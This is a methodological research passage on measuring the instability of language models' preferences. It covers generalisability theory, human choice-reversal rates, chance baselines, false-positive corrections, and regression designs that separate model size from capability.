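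Individual answers can be unstable even when their average is reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, but these are for scales that combine many items. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), ratings of personalization from single runs were much less reliable for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, but averaging four runs hid the difference.

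Repeating a test under the same conditions also misses any error common to every run. Generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with several raters and tasks, estimates how much each condition contributes to the error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory with simulated data in which three language models score 120 requests written by learners of English. Each model scores every request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions.

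| Source of variation in the scores | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between the requests | 1.089 |
| Wordings that rank the requests differently | 0.052 |
| Models that rank the requests differently | 0.154 |
| Combinations of wording and model that do so | 0.072 |
| Differences between runs, and unexplained error | 0.108 |

The generalisability coefficient is the first variance divided by the sum of all five. For one run with one wording and one model, it is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Repeat runs with the same wording and model agree more closely, at about 0.93, because the effects of wording and model stay the same and so look like lasting differences between the requests. Five such runs raise the coefficient only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88.

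A study of preferences would use pairs of options in place of the requests, with order, wording and context as the conditions. It would need to estimate a separate set of variances for each language model, because the aim is to compare models rather than average them.

Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which conditions matter before paying for the full study. In a safety benchmark, the choice of judging model contributed 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, while wording contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, differences between questions within each category contributed 72.2%. Messing also found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they didn't account for such conditions. Asking more questions doesn't fix this problem if they all share one wording.

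### Tests for the other kinds of instability

Detecting structural incoherence requires comparisons among three or more options, so the 200 pairs should include every possible pair within some sets of six options. Researchers can then calculate how often preferences form cycles and the minimum number of preferences that would have to be reversed to remove all cycles.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) provide a template for studying reflective instability. They asked people to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, showed them the choices that contradicted each other, and let them reconsider. Participants could say whether a choice had been a mistake, which Lucassen and colleagues did not ask GPT-4. A version for language models should also ask the model to reconsider choices that don't contradict each other. If the model revises these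 just as often, it is responding to the request to reconsider and not to the contradiction.

To measure the gap between stated and revealed preferences, researchers need to run each method twice so they can correct the agreement between them for the noise in each.

### How often do people reverse their choices?

People reverse roughly a fifth to a quarter of their choices when they face the same two options again and neither is obviously better. Jenke and King asked the same question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of answers changed. Better wording made no significant difference in four experiments.

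Two studies of moral choices left a longer gap between repeats. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) and *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated some of the pairs over about two weeks.

| Study | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues | Two profiles, such as political candidates | About 25% of repeated choices reversed |
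| Jenke and King | Mostly candidates or policies | 23.0% reversed |
| Spicer and colleagues | Two gambles | 19.3% reversed |
| Keswani and colleagues | Two kidney patients | 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Two kidney patients, controversial pairs | 12% to 14% differed from the usual one |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Two kidney patients, obvious pairs | 1% or less differed from the usual one |

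The kidney studies measure how often someone gives their less usual answer, while the other studies measure how often two answers differ. If someone gives their less usual answer 13% of the time, two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or 23%, of the time. The average for a group is somewhat lower when some people are steadier than others. Answers to the controversial kidney pairs therefore reversed about as often as answers to the surveys and gambles.

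A reversal rate of 23% corresponds to a within-context variance of 0.115, which can be compared directly with a model's. This human figure shows how much noise a given set of questions produces in people. It isn't a standard that models should meet, since an experimenter can bring a model's reversal rate close to zero by lowering the temperature. The noise in people also depends heavily on the questions. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* reports that instability in the surveys ranged from almost nothing for a question about gender to over 50% for a seven-point scale on environmental regulation. People and models should therefore answer the same pairs.

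PPC Land also reports that 1,500 respondents simulated with Claude were much more stable than the people they imitated. Claude was playing assigned characters, so this result is weak evidence about its own preferences.

### Fair comparisons between models

The results also need a chance baseline, which can be hard to guess. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* counts a model as locked to a position if the same letter wins a majority of 20 replies in each order. If a model chooses at random, each letter has a 41% chance of winning a majority, and the rest are ties. The same letter therefore wins in both orders 0.41² + 0.41², or 34%, of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine of 18 dilemmas, which isn't clearly more than chance would produce, while Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11, which probably is.

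Researchers can find such baselines by running simulated models through the whole analysis. One should answer at random, another should always pick option A, and a third should follow a single ranking with noise. The third shows how many cycles and violations of strong stochastic transitivity to expect from noise alone.

Models should also be compared on pairs where their preferences are similarly strong, because close choices flip most often. Keswani and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how difficult each repeated choice was for that person, and found that people were less stable on the harder ones. Strength and stability should be measured on separate trials, because otherwise a chance run of identical answers would make a preference look both strong and stable.

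Matching models on win rates works for measuring the effects of order, wording and context, but not for sampling noise. Two models that both pick the library 70% of the time have the same sampling variance, p(1 − p), so matching them removes the difference the study is trying to measure. To compare sampling noise, researchers need options whose difference they can measure independently, such as saving 100 lives in one place or 110 in another. A win rate that rises faster as this difference grows suggests a less noisy model, but it could also mean that the model gives more weight to the extra lives.

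Finally, a study with this many measures will produce false positives. Among 300 tests of effects that don't exist, about 15 will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/m, the second with 2 × 5%/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as significant. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, one result is significant under Bonferroni's correction and three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Choosing one main measure for each kind of instability in advance would reduce the problem further.

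### Separating size from capability

Four invented models show why a study needs to measure size and capability separately:

| Model | Parameters | Capability score | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, small | 10 billion | 50 | 40% |
| Older, large | 100 billion | 70 | 24% |
| Newer, small | 10 billion | 70 | 24% |
| Newer, large | 100 billion | 90 | 8% |

In this example, size reduces instability only by raising capability. The large models reverse 16% of their choices on average and the small ones 32%, but the two models with a score of 70 have the same reversal rate despite a tenfold difference in size.

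A regression applies the same logic to many models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) is a good starting point. The study tested 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on the Moral Machine's dilemmas and measured how far each one's priorities were from people's. The distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in size.

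Takemoto's regression allows each model family its own starting level and trend with size. It also includes release date, reasoning mode and an interaction between reasoning and size. Release date made no clear difference. Reasoning reduced the distance by about 20% at 10 billion parameters but by only 9% at 100 billion, so ignoring reasoning mode could bias the estimated effect of size.

The result isn't evidence about instability. Takemoto suggests that large models are more predictable because their distances from people's priorities are closer together, but that spread measures differences between models, not between one model's answers. Noise could also explain part of the main trend. Random answers show no priorities, so a noisy model will appear far from people's priorities even if its underlying ones are similar. The regression also has no term for capability or distillation, and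 the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates.

A version for preference instability could be

instability = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × capability + β₃ × distillation + β₄ × post-training + β₅ × reasoning + family effects + error

The terms for distillation, post-training and reasoning are 1 if the model has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. β₁ is then the expected difference between two models that differ tenfold in size but are otherwise alike. Researchers should also fit the regression without capability, to estimate the whole effect of building a larger model. Larger models are usually more capable because they are larger, so the regression that includes capability estimates only the part of the effect that remains at equal capability.

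The effects of size and capability are hard to separate if the two rise together. A correlation of 0.95 between them makes the standard error of β₁ 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation, compared with only 1.15 times for a correlation of 0.5. The main reason to include checkpoints, distilled models and both old and new families is to lower this correlation. The capability score should come from tests with open answers, such as maths or programming, because a multiple-choice exam has the same format as the forced choices.

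### Which results would show growth, decline or no trend?

The answer could differ for each kind of instability. Some results would also look like a trend without being one.

| Kind | Growth with size | Decline with size | No trend, despite appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Win rates rise more slowly with the measured gap between options | Win rates rise faster with the gap | Larger models are steadier only because they misread fewer questions |
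| Prompt sensitivity | Order and wording cause larger shifts, relative to the spread of preferences | They cause smaller shifts | Larger models flip less only because fewer of their choices are close |
| Context dependence | Changing the task causes larger shifts, relative to the spread of preferences | It causes smaller shifts | More shifts are significant in larger models, but their relative size is the same |
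| Structural incoherence | Cycles and minimum reversals increasingly exceed those of a simulated single ranking | The excess shrinks | Cycles become rarer only as fast as the fall in noise predicts |
| Reflective instability | Models revise more preferences, after subtracting revisions where there was no contradiction | They revise fewer | Larger models revise a greater share of fewer contradictions, so the number of revisions stays the same |
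| Gap between stated and revealed preference | Agreement falls after correcting for noise | Agreement rises after correcting for noise | Agreement rises only because the answers are less noisy |

A small study will often miss a real trend, so a non-significant slope isn't enough to show that there is none. Researchers should decide in advance what change would be too small to matter, such as a rise or fall of two percentage points in the reversal rate for every tenfold increase in model size. If the slope's whole confidence interval lies within that range, they can conclude that there is no meaningful trend. If the interval extends beyond the range but also includes zero, they need to test more models.

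The slopes may also differ between families. If instability rose with size in three families and fell in three others, the average slope could be close to zero even though instability changed with size in all six. The effect of size would then depend on how developers train their models, and the next step would be to train models of the same sizes in two different ways.
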